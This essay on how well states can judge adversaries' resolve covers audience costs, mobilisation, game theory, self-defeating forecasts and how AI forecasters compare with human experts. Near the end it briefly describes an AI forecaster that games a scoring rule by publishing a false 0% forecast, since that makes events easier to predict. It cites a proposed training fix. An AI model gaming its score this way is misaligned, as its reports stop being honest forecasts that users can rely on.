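Earlier fighting was an ambiguous precedent. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran gave warning and then fired missiles at a base in Qatar in response to the American strikes, and the fighting stopped after 12 days. An American official could have concluded that Iran would rather settle than take more damage, while an Iranian official could have concluded that the Americans wanted short wars and would tire of a long one. Both conclusions would have been reasonable, and each official would have gone into the next war expecting the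 other side to give in first.

A memorandum in June 2026 did not settle the conflict, so opposite accounts of who misjudged whom are still plausible. The United States and Israel may have overestimated what superior force could make Iran concede. Iran's leaders may have underestimated how long their enemies would keep up the pressure, or how much Iran would lose by resisting. Or neither side may have been badly wrong about the other, and they may have fought because of a commitment problem, which better estimates of the losses each would tolerate would not have solved.

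If the attackers wanted a lasting limit on Iran's nuclear programme, they needed the Iranian government's cooperation. Strong states did much worse in Sullivan's study when their aims required the other side to comply. An observer could therefore correctly predict that American and Israeli forces would hit nearly everything they aimed at, but still misjudge what this would achieve.

An unsettled war also provides only partial evidence about how much damage each side will tolerate. If Iran has refused a demand after a certain amount of damage, it was willing to bear at least that much rather than accept, but we cannot tell whether it would have given in after slightly more, or never. The United States and Israel may likewise be willing to bear much greater losses than they have so far. A pause in the fighting does not show that either side has reached its limit, because a government may stop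 to rearm or wait for a better moment.

### Why failures are a biased sample

Ukraine and Iran show that a good estimate of material power can coexist with deep uncertainty about resolve. We cannot infer from them how often analysts misjudge power or resolve, because people investigate intelligence after something has gone wrong and pay much less attention to crises in which everyone judged correctly and the two sides reached a deal.

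Suppose analysts assess an adversary's resolve in 100 crises and misjudge it in 10. War follows in 5 of those 10 crises and in 5 of the other 90. A historian who studied only the 10 wars would find a misjudgement in half of them, and might conclude that analysts are wrong half the time, when their actual error rate is 10%.

Hindsight also affects which events seem to have mattered. In August 1962, East German guards shot Peter Fechter, a young man trying to escape over the Berlin Wall, and left him to die. Many histories of the crisis do not mention him, so a researcher who used them to choose the important events would have missed his death. But in the State Department cables that Katagiri and Min analysed, it coincides with a very large rise in threatening private messages.

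A fairer comparison would need forecasts that analysts wrote before each crisis, including crises that ended quietly, with separate estimates of who would win and what each side would endure. Even then, when a government gives way early or gets what it wants without a fight, nobody finds out how much it would have been willing to lose.

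## How leaders raise or lower their own resolve

Even a correct estimate of resolve can go out of date within a day, because during a crisis leaders can change how willing they are to fight.

Suppose again that p is 0.6 and that war would cost each side 0.1, so war is worth 0.3 to B. A offers B 0.35, which B's leader would accept. But before replying, he promises on television never to take less than 0.40. Breaking this promise would lose him votes and authority that he values at 0.1 of the prize. Accepting 0.35 is now worth only 0.25 to him, less than war, so he refuses. An analyst who correctly predicted before the broadcast that B would take 0.35 would need to revise that prediction. Neither p nor B's cost of war has changed, but B now demands at least 0.40, as much as a state with no cost of war would.

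A leader can also change the value of war, or let someone else decide.

| What B's leader does | Value of accepting 0.35 | Value of war | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.30 | accepts |
| Makes a public pledge that costs 0.1 to break | 0.25 | 0.30 | refuses |
| Spends 0.04 on a display that would not help in a war | 0.31 | 0.26 | accepts |
| Spends 0.04 on mobilisation that lowers p to 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.36 | refuses |
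| Lets a general decide who feels only 40% of the cost of war | 0.35 | 0.36 | refuses |
| Promises voters not to fight, at a cost of 0.1 if he does | 0.35 | 0.20 | accepts |

### Public threats

The political damage a leader suffers for breaking the pledge is called an audience cost. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. In the model, the audience cost of backing down rises as the public confrontation goes on. If it rose by 0.01 a day, B's leader would still accept 0.35 on the fourth day but not on the sixth.

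In Fearon's model, the visible balance of forces and interests has no direct effect on who backs down once the crisis has begun. The side that can create larger audience costs is less likely to back down. Fearon suggested that democracies have this advantage, but Slantchev (2012) points out in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* that this was a working hypothesis, which the model did not prove.

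A pledge can win a better deal if the other side hears it in time. A would rather give B 0.40 and keep 0.60 than fight a war worth 0.5 to A. But B's leader gains nothing by promising to hold out for more than the penalty would make him willing to fight for. If he had promised to hold out for 0.45, with the same penalty of 0.1, A could still offer 0.40. He would break his promise and accept, and the penalty would leave him with 0.30.

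Pledges are most dangerous when both leaders make them. Suppose A's leader has also promised never to take less than 0.62 and would lose 0.12 by breaking that promise. A now refuses anything below 0.62 and B refuses anything below 0.40, so no division satisfies both, and the states go to war even if each knows everything about the other. This happens because the two penalties add up to 0.22, which is more than the 0.2 width of the original bargaining range.

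### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a claim of resolve believable. He ties his hands by exposing himself to a penalty that he will suffer only if he fails to carry out his threat. He sinks costs by spending money that he cannot get back whatever happens.

A pure sunk cost does not make a leader more willing to fight, because it lowers the value of war and the value of settlement by the same amount. But it can reveal how much he values the prize. Suppose spending 10 billion dollars would persuade A to give up another tenth of the prize. A government that values the whole prize at 200 billion would gain 20 billion, so it would spend the money, while one that values it at 50 billion would gain only 5 billion and would not.

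Leaders never bluff in Fearon's model, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war, because a leader who makes a pledge loses nothing if the rival gives way, whereas one who sinks costs has already spent them. Fearon recognised that real leaders seem to bluff sometimes, and called this a puzzle for the theory.

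In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek added two kinds of signaling cost to the two already known. A leader incurs one kind in instalments and can later reduce the other. In Quek's experiments, high costs of any of the four kinds could make a signal more credible, but reducible costs could do so even when low.

Audience costs reveal resolve only if there is some danger of war. As with the arbitrator discussed earlier, a procedure that always keeps the peace must give resolved and reluctant leaders the same payoff. Liu (2021) finds in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* that this still holds when leaders face audience costs, once any penalty at home is subtracted. A mediator determined to prevent war therefore learns nothing about which leaders are resolved.

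Pledges can still be harmful. Liu asks whether peace is possible under some arrangement of audience costs, but two leaders who have already promised too much may be stuck with an arrangement that prevents it.

Liu finds that peace also depends on political bias, the difference between what a war would cost a leader and what it would cost the citizens. In the earlier example of hidden strength with total war costs of 0.3, the strongest B needed 0.55 of the prize and A needed 0.35, so a guaranteed peace was possible. If only the leaders' views counted and each leader felt a third of their side's cost, the leaders would need 0.65 and 0.45. Those shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no procedure could guarantee peace.

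### Mobilisation

Mobilising an army looks like a sunk cost because the government pays for it even if there is no war. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argued that mobilising also ties the government's hands, because a mobilised army is more likely to win, which makes fighting more attractive relative to retreat.

In his model, A holds a territory and does not know how much B values it. A pays for forces to defend the territory, and B then decides how much to spend on its own forces. A can give up, attack or stand firm. If A stands firm, B must attack or back down.

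Suppose A values the territory at 50 billion dollars and has spent 10 billion on its forces. A war would cost each side another 8 billion, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on forces. If B also values the territory at 50 billion but spends only 1 billion on its forces, its chance of winning is one in eleven. That chance is worth about 4.5 billion, less than the 8 billion cost of fighting, so B would back down. If B spends 12 billion, its chance of winning is worth about 27 billion, so it would fight.

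The best choice for B depends on how much it values the territory.

| Value of the territory to B | B's spending on forces | Result | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | none | B leaves A alone | 0 |
| 50 billion | 12 billion | war | about 7 billion |
| 90 billion | 53 billion | A gives up | 37 billion |

If B cares strongly enough about the territory, it does not have to fight, because it builds an army that A would rather not face. Slantchev (2004), a draft of the same article, describes how states with a moderate interest fight while those with a weaker or stronger interest do not. In the models of Banks and of Fey and Ramsay, a state that expects more from war always runs at least as high a risk of war as one that expects less. Those results assume that a state cannot change what war is worth to it, but here B does so by mobilising. An analyst who knew exactly how much B cared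 would still have to work out how large an army B would raise.

Mobilisation is also an imperfect signal of resolve. In Slantchev's model, unlike Fearon's, states can bluff, so a rival that has called up its troops may still intend to back down.

In the middle row, the states fight even though neither is still hiding anything, since B's spending has shown A how much B values the territory. Each side has enough forces to make fighting better than retreat, but not enough to frighten the other into giving up. Slantchev presents this as a new explanation for war, but it depends on the states being unable to share the territory. Once both have paid for their forces, war is worth about 15 billion to A and 19 billion to B, whereas half the territory would be worth 25 billion to each. The model explains well how two governments can become willing to fight, but less well why they would not then compromise.

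### Letting someone or something else decide

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy in the 1960s, compared some crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

A leader can do something similar by giving the decision to a person who minds war less. In the first table, B's general feels only 0.04 of the 0.1 in harm that war would do, so he values war at 0.36 and refuses an offer that the leader would have accepted. An analyst who had studied only the leader would wrongly expect B to accept.

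Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, point out that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. The Soviet Union went further with a system called Dead Hand. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it gave an official in a protected bunker the authority to launch. The system was only partly automatic, because that official still made the final decision.

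A fully automatic system would remove the choice of whether to retaliate. It would launch even if retaliation no longer served any purpose, which could make the threat credible. But it can influence a rival only if the rival knows about it and believes that nobody can switch it off. It might also launch by mistake.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested automated nuclear threats on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help Estonia in certain ways. An explicit nuclear threat was more credible and effective than a vague one. All three studies found some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or effective, but the results were inconsistent. The automated threat also increased public support for military spending compared with the vague one, so a government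 that used it might later face a better-armed opponent.

These results show how people respond to a description of an automatic system. A real government would have to persuade its rival that the system existed and worked as described, which may be the harder part.

### Do audience costs bind real leaders?

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) used survey experiments to provide the first direct evidence of audience costs. He found them under a wide range of conditions, and they were larger when the leader escalated further before backing down. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that both tying hands and sinking costs affected how members of the Israeli parliament judged resolve.

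Voters may dislike a broken threat but dislike a war more. If a president would lose 10 points of approval by backing down and 15 by fighting, public opinion gives him no reason to fight. Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* criticizes Tomz's work for not comparing audience costs with the political cost of going to war. It reports two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

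Audience costs are hard to find in history even if they matter. If a pledge works, the rival gives way and the leader incurs no audience costs. If leaders expect a failed bluff to bring high audience costs, they will avoid bluffing. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard therefore looked in the records of crises since 1945 for signs that leaders or their opponents had taken audience costs into account. The crises included Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis.

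*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) found hardly any signs of audience costs. Leaders nearly always kept their threats vague so that they could change course. Voters cared more about whether a policy was sensible than about whether it matched an earlier threat, and they cared about national honour whether or not their leader had made a threat. Authoritarian opponents did not seem to reason about democratic politics as the theory assumes. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for not carrying out a threat. Audience costs played a secondary part in a few crises, where the public had wanted a hard line from the start.

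The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion about President Kennedy in *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues 2014). Despite his strong public rhetoric, Kennedy did not think he had committed himself to preventing South Vietnam's defeat no matter what it took. The other scholars in the forum mostly agreed that the case counted against audience costs theory. Richard Betts, a political scientist, was only half convinced, because planning to withdraw without victory is not the same as planning to accept defeat.

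Trachtenberg had argued that democratic leaders avoid binding themselves, and that opponents ignore their public commitments anyway. Slantchev replied that these claims are hard to reconcile, since a leader has little reason to avoid a commitment that has no effect. He also found support for the theory in Trachtenberg's own cases. During the Fashoda crisis between Britain and France, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, had to take a public position to satisfy an angry country, and then could not make even minor concessions. In 1911 the German minister Kiderlen stirred up nationalist feeling over Morocco, and his government suffered serious political damage when it backed down.

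The German case also shows that a real audience cost can be too small to prevent a retreat. One reason, suggested in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), is that a government may accept a large audience cost if it expects the resulting peace to last.

Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share the critics' doubts about audience costs but do not think case studies can settle the question. They seem right that case studies cannot settle whether audience costs decide many crises, but the cases are better evidence that most leaders leave themselves a way out. An explicit promise to a public that already wants a hard line should change an analyst's estimate of resolve a good deal, and much more than a warning of unspecified "grave consequences" should.

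### Making it easier to back down

Leaders can also limit the damage they suffer from breaking a pledge, and Snyder and Borghard list several ways to do so. A leader can say that the rival's action was not the kind he had threatened to punish, or that a concession on another issue has made force unnecessary. He can claim to have carried out the threat through a mild measure, such as a boycott, or say that he is giving way to neutral countries rather than to his enemy.

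A rival can help lower a leader's resolve without making threats or giving up more of the prize. Suppose A still offers 0.35 but adds a ceremony and a minor concession elsewhere that let B's leader claim he has kept his word. If he then loses only 0.04 by breaking his pledge, instead of 0.1, accepting is worth 0.31 and B takes the offer.

A pledge can also lower a leader's resolve. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that if voters punish inconsistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. In the first table, such a promise reduces B's value for war to 0.20, so B would accept much less than before. A leader might still make the promise to win an election, and his foreign rival would benefit.

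### Power is also a choice

Power is not a fixed fact either. Governments decide what weapons to build, which of them to hide and how they would use them.

A small example shows why B might keep A uncertain about whether it has armed, as states do in Meirowitz and Sartori's *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*. Suppose A's chance of winning a war, p, is 0.7 if B does not arm and 0.3 if it does. Arming costs B 0.3, and war costs each side 0.05. A cannot see whether B has armed. It can demand 0.35, which B will accept either way, or 0.75, which B will accept only if it has not armed.

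If A were sure that B had armed, it would demand 0.35. But then B would do better not to spend money on arms, since it would get 0.65 anyway. If A were sure that B had not armed, it would demand 0.75, which would leave B with 0.25. B would then do better to arm and fight, for a payoff of 0.35. So B cannot be predictable in equilibrium. It arms 80% of the time, A makes the larger demand 75% of the time, and there is a 60% chance of war.

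A perfect record of B's past would not tell A whether B had armed this time. But A could find out by looking at B's factories, because the weapons exist before A makes its demand. If A could see the weapons, B would arm openly, A would demand 0.35, and there would be no war.

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises a similar result from his work with Alexandre Debs. Most large and rapid changes in the balance of power come from military investments. If a rival can see such an investment perfectly, it will threaten to attack before the new weapons are ready. The state considering the investment expects this threat and does not invest, so there is no war. Better surveillance can therefore deter an investment as well as detect it.

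Resolve can change faster than military power. If B can add at most two brigades a month, a rival can use last week's satellite pictures to work out the largest army B could have today. But B's leader could have made a pledge of any size in a speech since then. B also has to pay for its arms whether or not anyone attacks, while its leader is penalized only for breaking a pledge.

A pledge is easier to see than a hidden weapon, because it has to be public to create an audience cost. An analyst will know about a pledge within minutes, whereas the weapon may stay secret for years. But if A's leader has just made a pledge of his own, he may hear B's too late to adjust.

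These differences are only a matter of degree. A new plan of attack can change p overnight without any new weapons, and the value a country places on its capital city may hardly change in a century. But much of an army's strength must exist before a war begins, while a leader can change his resolve after his rival has made its last offer. An estimate that B will accept 0.35 is therefore conditional on B's leader not committing himself first. Whether anyone could predict that commitment is a separate question.

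## Whether a choice not yet made can be forecast

Intelligence analysts distinguish secrets, which somebody knows and a spy could steal, from mysteries, which nobody has settled yet. Nye (1996), in *Testimony of Joseph Nye*, explained the difference to an American commission on intelligence. The size of the warhead on a Soviet missile was a secret, but whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in Russia a year later was a mystery, because Yeltsin did not know either.

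Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the council that writes America's national intelligence estimates, similarly distinguishes puzzles from mysteries in *Risks and Riddles*, an article in Smithsonian magazine. A puzzle has an answer even if nobody can find it, while the answer to a mystery depends on things that have yet to happen. For a mystery, analysts can only identify the main factors and judge how they might interact. Treverton suggests that American agencies might have done better on Iraq's weapons if they had thought less about technical details and more about Saddam Hussein, who may have feared his neighbours more than the United States and boasted of weapons he did not have.

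Leaders can also be wrong about what they themselves will do or endure. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defensive perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea, where the United States had already withdrawn its troops. But when North Korea invaded in June, President Truman sent American forces to fight. Petit (2019) recounts that the decision stunned General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander in the region. On the day of the invasion General Omar Bradley, the most senior American officer, apparently had little idea that the government might fight to save South Korea. A spy who had read every American plan that spring would probably have reported that the United States would stay out.

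But someone else may be able to predict a choice that the leader cannot. According to *The United States and the Causes of War* (Ellis, 2026), American leaders suspected that the Soviet bloc was testing their resolve and might invade other countries next. An outsider who knew how they thought about Communism might have guessed that an invasion would change their minds, though this is much easier to see afterwards.

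A leader may not know what he will choose, but that does not prove that nobody can forecast it. Two stronger arguments against predictability are that leaders in a standoff have reason to act at random and that they can react to the forecast.

### Randomness in a standoff

Suppose States A and B must each decide, at the same moment, whether to stand firm or yield. The payoffs are as follows.

| | B stands firm | B yields |
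|---|---|---|
| A stands firm | both get −0.5 | A gets 1, B gets 0 |
| A yields | A gets 0, B gets 1 | both get 0.5 |

If B stands firm with probability q, A expects a payoff of 1 − 1.5q from standing firm and 0.5 − 0.5q from yielding. These are equal when q is 0.5, so A is then indifferent between the two choices. B is also indifferent if A stands firm half the time, so neither state can gain by changing its plan. This is an equilibrium in mixed strategies, meaning that each state chooses its action with set probabilities. They fight a quarter of the time. An analyst who knew every payoff exactly could say only that B had a 50% chance of standing firm.

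In *Why prediction is pointless*, Collins quotes a passage about "radical skeptics", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people who doubt that anyone can forecast politics. According to the passage, these skeptics can point out that many games have equilibria of this kind. They can also argue that when the stakes are high, players try to outguess each other until the results look as random as the stock market.

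In the mixed equilibrium, however, if A becomes more willing to fight, B becomes more likely to stand firm and A's own behaviour does not change. Suppose war would cost A only 0.25 instead of 0.5. A still stands firm half the time, because that keeps B indifferent, but B now has to stand firm two-thirds of the time to keep A indifferent. It is hard to believe that real governments behave this way.

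The same game also has two equilibria without randomness. In one, A stands firm and B yields, and in the other, B stands firm and A yields. If both governments expect A to stand firm, perhaps because it always has, B does best to yield. An analyst can't predict from the payoffs alone which equilibrium the states will reach, but might be able to with the history of their earlier disputes.

The economist John Harsanyi gave another reply in 1973 by showing that behaviour can look random to everyone else even though nobody is randomising. Suppose each leader has a slight private inclination that adds anything from −0.02 to 0.02 to the value he places on standing firm, with every amount equally likely. He stands firm if the amount is positive and yields if it is negative. His rival sees a 50% chance of either, but the leader knows what he will do. Harsanyi proved that such small hidden differences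 can reproduce the mixed equilibria of almost all games.

If this is what happens in a crisis, an analyst who knew the leader's inclination could predict his choice. But the analyst would have to measure how the leader values the outcomes to within about a hundredth of the prize's value, and the inclination might come from a bad night's sleep or the last adviser he spoke to. Harsanyi's result therefore shows that the choice may be predictable in principle, but analysts are unlikely to be able to predict it from speeches and trade figures.

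Players sometimes have a good reason to randomise, because it hides what they are going to do. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined the Soviet Union choosing whether to bomb New York or Los Angeles. If the United States put all its missile defences around the right city, it would have a 75% chance of stopping the attack. Since it could only guess which city, its overall chance would be 37.5%. If the Soviet Union added three more cities to its list, the chance would fall to 15%.

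Deliberate randomness is a better reason to doubt forecasts of where an army will strike than forecasts of whether its government will fight. An attacker wants to hide its target, whichever city it picks. In the standoff, only a leader who means to yield has something to hide, because a leader who means to stand firm wants his rival to know it and yield. Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, interpret a mixed strategy as a combination of deliberate randomising and the rival's uncertainty. They find that players randomise deliberately in games where their best replies form a cycle, as when the defender moves its missiles to the threatened city and the attacker then switches to another. The standoff has no such cycle, since once one side stands firm and the other yields, neither wants to change.

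### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose somebody publishes a forecast, f, of the chance that B's leader will stand firm. The more firmness people expect of him, the less he feels he has to prove, so let the actual chance be 0.8 − 0.6f. A forecast of 80% makes the chance 32%, and a forecast of 20% makes it 68%. But a forecast of 50% makes it 50%, so that forecast is correct even though the leader reacted to it. A forecaster who started at 80% and kept replacing the forecast with the chance it produced would go to 32%, 61%, 44% and 54%, getting closer to 50% each time.

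In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because public forecasts could defeat themselves. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the economist Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year about election polls, replied with a theorem from topology. On a graph with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The curve of actual results cannot start below the diagonal, because no chance is less than 0%, and it cannot end above it, because no chance is more than 100%. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct even after it is published.

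The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this requires knowing how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. If B's leader gave the forecast half as much weight, making the chance 0.8 − 0.3f, the correct forecast would be about 62% instead of 50%. Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion is also limited within economics, where Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even for an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

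The curve may also have a break. Suppose B's leader is certain to stand firm if the published probability that he will do so is below 50%, and certain to yield otherwise. Then no published number is correct. Scriven made this objection to Simon's work on elections. Some voters might change sides once a poll showed their candidate winning, which would make the result jump at 50%. Such jumps seem at least as likely when the outcome depends on one leader as when it depends on millions of voters, whose different reactions may partly cancel out.

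*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that a forecaster can deal with jumps by randomising the forecast. With this leader, the forecaster could publish 49% half the time and 51% the other half. The leader would stand firm half the time, so the forecasts would be right on average. But he would always stand firm after a forecast of 49% and never after one of 51%, so neither forecast would be right taken separately.

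Perdomo also warns that forecasts can match events and still explain nothing. If a leader stood firm with whatever probability the forecast gave, forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would all be correct. But his rival would know what he was going to do only if the forecast were 0% or 100%.

Perdomo's method has to learn how people react to forecasts by trying many forecasts on them. According to one of his formulas, about 6,300 observations are enough to be 95% sure that the average error is below 10 percentage points. Fewer might be enough in practice, but no leader goes through thousands of crises, so the method is more promising for hospital patients, say, than for heads of government.

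A forecaster that aims only for a good score may not publish the correct number even if it has worked it out. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an online essay about AI forecasters, describes this problem. Suppose the chance that B's leader stands firm is 0.2 + 0.5f, where f is the published forecast, so that 40% is the correct forecast. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if he stands firm and 0 if he yields. The average penalty is 0.24 for a forecast of 40% but only 0.20 for a forecast of 0%, even though he would still stand firm a fifth of the time. The lower forecast scores better because it makes his behaviour easier to predict. Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, propose training the forecaster as if its forecasts had no effect on events, which in this example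 would lead it back to 40%.

These difficulties disappear if B's leader never learns the forecast. But A presumably wants to use the forecast, and its actions may reveal what it expects. If A suddenly raises its demand from 0.65 to 0.70, B may infer that A expects B to give in. Scriven advised a forecaster with secret information about an opponent to save it until there was a great deal to gain, because using the information would reveal it.

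A can avoid part of the problem, as it does in the ultimatum game, by asking what B would do if A demanded 0.70 instead of asking what B will do. The question then includes A's demand, so a good forecast accounts for B's reaction to it.

### A leader who wants to defy prediction

Scriven argued that even a secret forecast could be impossible. He imagined a person who cares more about proving the forecaster wrong than about which option he picks. This person knows everything the forecaster knows and can work out what follows from it before he has to choose. If the forecaster's information implied that the person would stand firm, he would work this out and yield. The information must therefore imply either a false forecast or none at all. Reversing the forecast would not help, because the person would work out the reversal too. Scriven still thought that such a choice could have a cause and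 that we might explain it exactly afterwards.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found that this argument tacitly assumes that the forecaster and the person can both finish their calculations. The forecaster has to work out what the person will calculate, and the person has to repeat the forecaster's calculation. The more one calculates, the more the other has to, and there may be no point at which both have done enough.

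If only the forecaster finishes, the person cannot discover the forecast in time, and it comes true. If the forecaster does not finish, he can only guess, but he failed for lack of computing time, and a faster forecaster might have succeeded. Lewis and Richardson also considered a person with unlimited time to calculate, and replied that he might have to go on calculating forever. They accepted that for any forecaster there could be a person he could not predict, but denied that Scriven had shown there could be a person whom no forecaster could predict.

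Their reply seems right, and it favours an analyst who can calculate far more than the leader under study. A human leader cannot reproduce in his head what a large computer has concluded from millions of documents, though he could still make his choice unpredictable by tossing a coin.

Scriven's other condition, that the person cares most about being unpredictable, also limits what his argument shows about war. Suppose a settlement is worth 0.35 to B's leader and war is worth 0.30. He would choose war just to defy a forecast that he would settle only if surprising the forecaster were worth more than 0.05 to him, a twentieth of the prize. If the settlement were worth 0.50, the surprise would have to be worth more than 0.20. Few leaders would value surprising a foreign analyst that much. The argument is strongest when the leader is nearly indifferent between settlement and war. Hard bargaining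 can lead to this, because A does not want to offer B much more than B needs to accept.

### What a probability is worth

People who call a leader's choice unpredictable may mean that no amount of information would be enough to predict it. That would be true if the leader let a quantum device decide, as Scriven suggested someone could. It is hard to think of a government that has decided on war this way.

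A more plausible claim is that public information is not enough, because the decisive fact may be a remark to an adviser or a slight inclination of the kind Harsanyi described. Nye thought that open sources, including good journalism and academic work, were often the best help with mysteries. As an illustration, he supposed that they might provide 80% of the solution to a typical mystery, but perhaps only 10% for a question about North Korea. The usefulness of public data therefore depends on the country, and better access could improve a forecast even when better analysis could not.

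People may also mean only that the best possible forecast is a probability. This is nearly always true of a choice that a leader has yet to make. Even if Vladimir Putin did not decide to invade Ukraine until February 2022, an analyst could have judged in November 2021 that an invasion was likely. Grofman (1974) argued in *Rational choice models and self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies* that we can predict the probabilities of people's actions even when they respond to prophecies about themselves, as long as they choose what they expect to be best for them.

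The case for forecasting is that leaders' character and interests, and the institutions they work in, make some choices more likely than others. Suppose a prime minister has backed down in three earlier crises, her coalition would collapse if she went to war, and her country sells most of its exports to the rival. She may not know what she will do, but few people would put the chance that she stands firm at 50%. Scriven himself granted that much human behaviour is predictable even when the person knows the prediction.

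A forecast of whether a leader will stand firm should be calibrated, meaning that leaders stand firm in about 70% of the cases in which the forecaster says 70%. It should also distinguish between leaders. If half of all leaders stand firm, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated but no help. A forecaster who correctly says 80% for half of them and 20% for the rest gives a government information it can act on.

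A can make a good offer without being certain of the least B will accept. Suppose again that p is 0.6 and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, so war is worth 0.5 to A and B normally accepts anything above 0.30. The mood of B's leader, which nobody can foresee, not even him, can raise or lower the least he will accept by up to 0.03. If A offers 0.30, there is a 50% chance of war, and A's average payoff is 0.60. If A offers 0.33, the leader accepts whatever his mood, and A gets 0.67.

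If the moods could change his minimum by up to 0.10 either way, A would have to offer 0.40 to be sure of avoiding war. A would do better on average by offering 0.35 and accepting a 25% chance of war. In this example, A starts to take such risks once the moods can move the minimum by more than about 0.067 either way, which is a third of the two sides' combined losses from war.

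## What current AI systems can predict about an adversary

An AI system might be better than a human analyst at estimating how likely a leader is to make a particular choice, even if he hasn't decided yet. Researchers have tested AI systems on forecasting world events, imitating leaders and predicting an opponent's next move in a simulated crisis. The systems do best at forecasting events, and the strongest now roughly match expert humans at it. But a government can't learn the least a rival would accept from event forecasts alone.

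### Forecasting events

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared AI systems with professional forecasters since 2024. Both groups give probabilities for the same future events, and the AI systems cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus scores the combined forecasts of the best AI systems against the professionals' combined forecasts. A score of 0 means the two groups did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores so far.

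| Tournament | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in the summer of 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system, down from nine in the spring.

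According to Metaculus's fuller breakdown of the spring results, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions that both teams answered, but the AI team often won by larger margins. The AI team was ahead on questions about quantities and behind on yes-or-no questions, although the samples were small. Whether a government will attack or give way is usually a yes-or-no question. The tournament covered geopolitics as well as topics such as Tesla's deliveries, and Metaculus did not score geopolitics separately.

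AI systems have also done well in open competition. In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A year earlier the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that AI could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says the two are now close. He thinks he overrated subjective judgement, which people often use because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour, and one read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, but he also says they are sometimes overconfident and miss connections other forecasters would make.

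A second comparison, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, points out that the human forecasts date from 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and had seldom updated their answers. Good Judgment also complains that many of the questions are about things like football goals and record temperatures, and that few resemble the new geopolitical situations its clients ask about.

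Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and the AI systems can see the market price. One older model's forecasts followed those prices almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.994. Dominus (2026) checked 527 entrants in August and found none that had demonstrably beaten the price, though the superforecasters hadn't either. An AI system could therefore match expert humans partly by repeating what other people already think. That would help less in a private negotiation, because there is unlikely to be a prediction market on the minimum terms a foreign leader would accept.

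Even an accurate forecast of war may contain very little information about resolve. In the ultimatum game with hidden costs, a forecaster who always put the chance of war at 37.5% would be right on average without knowing whether any particular B was resolved.

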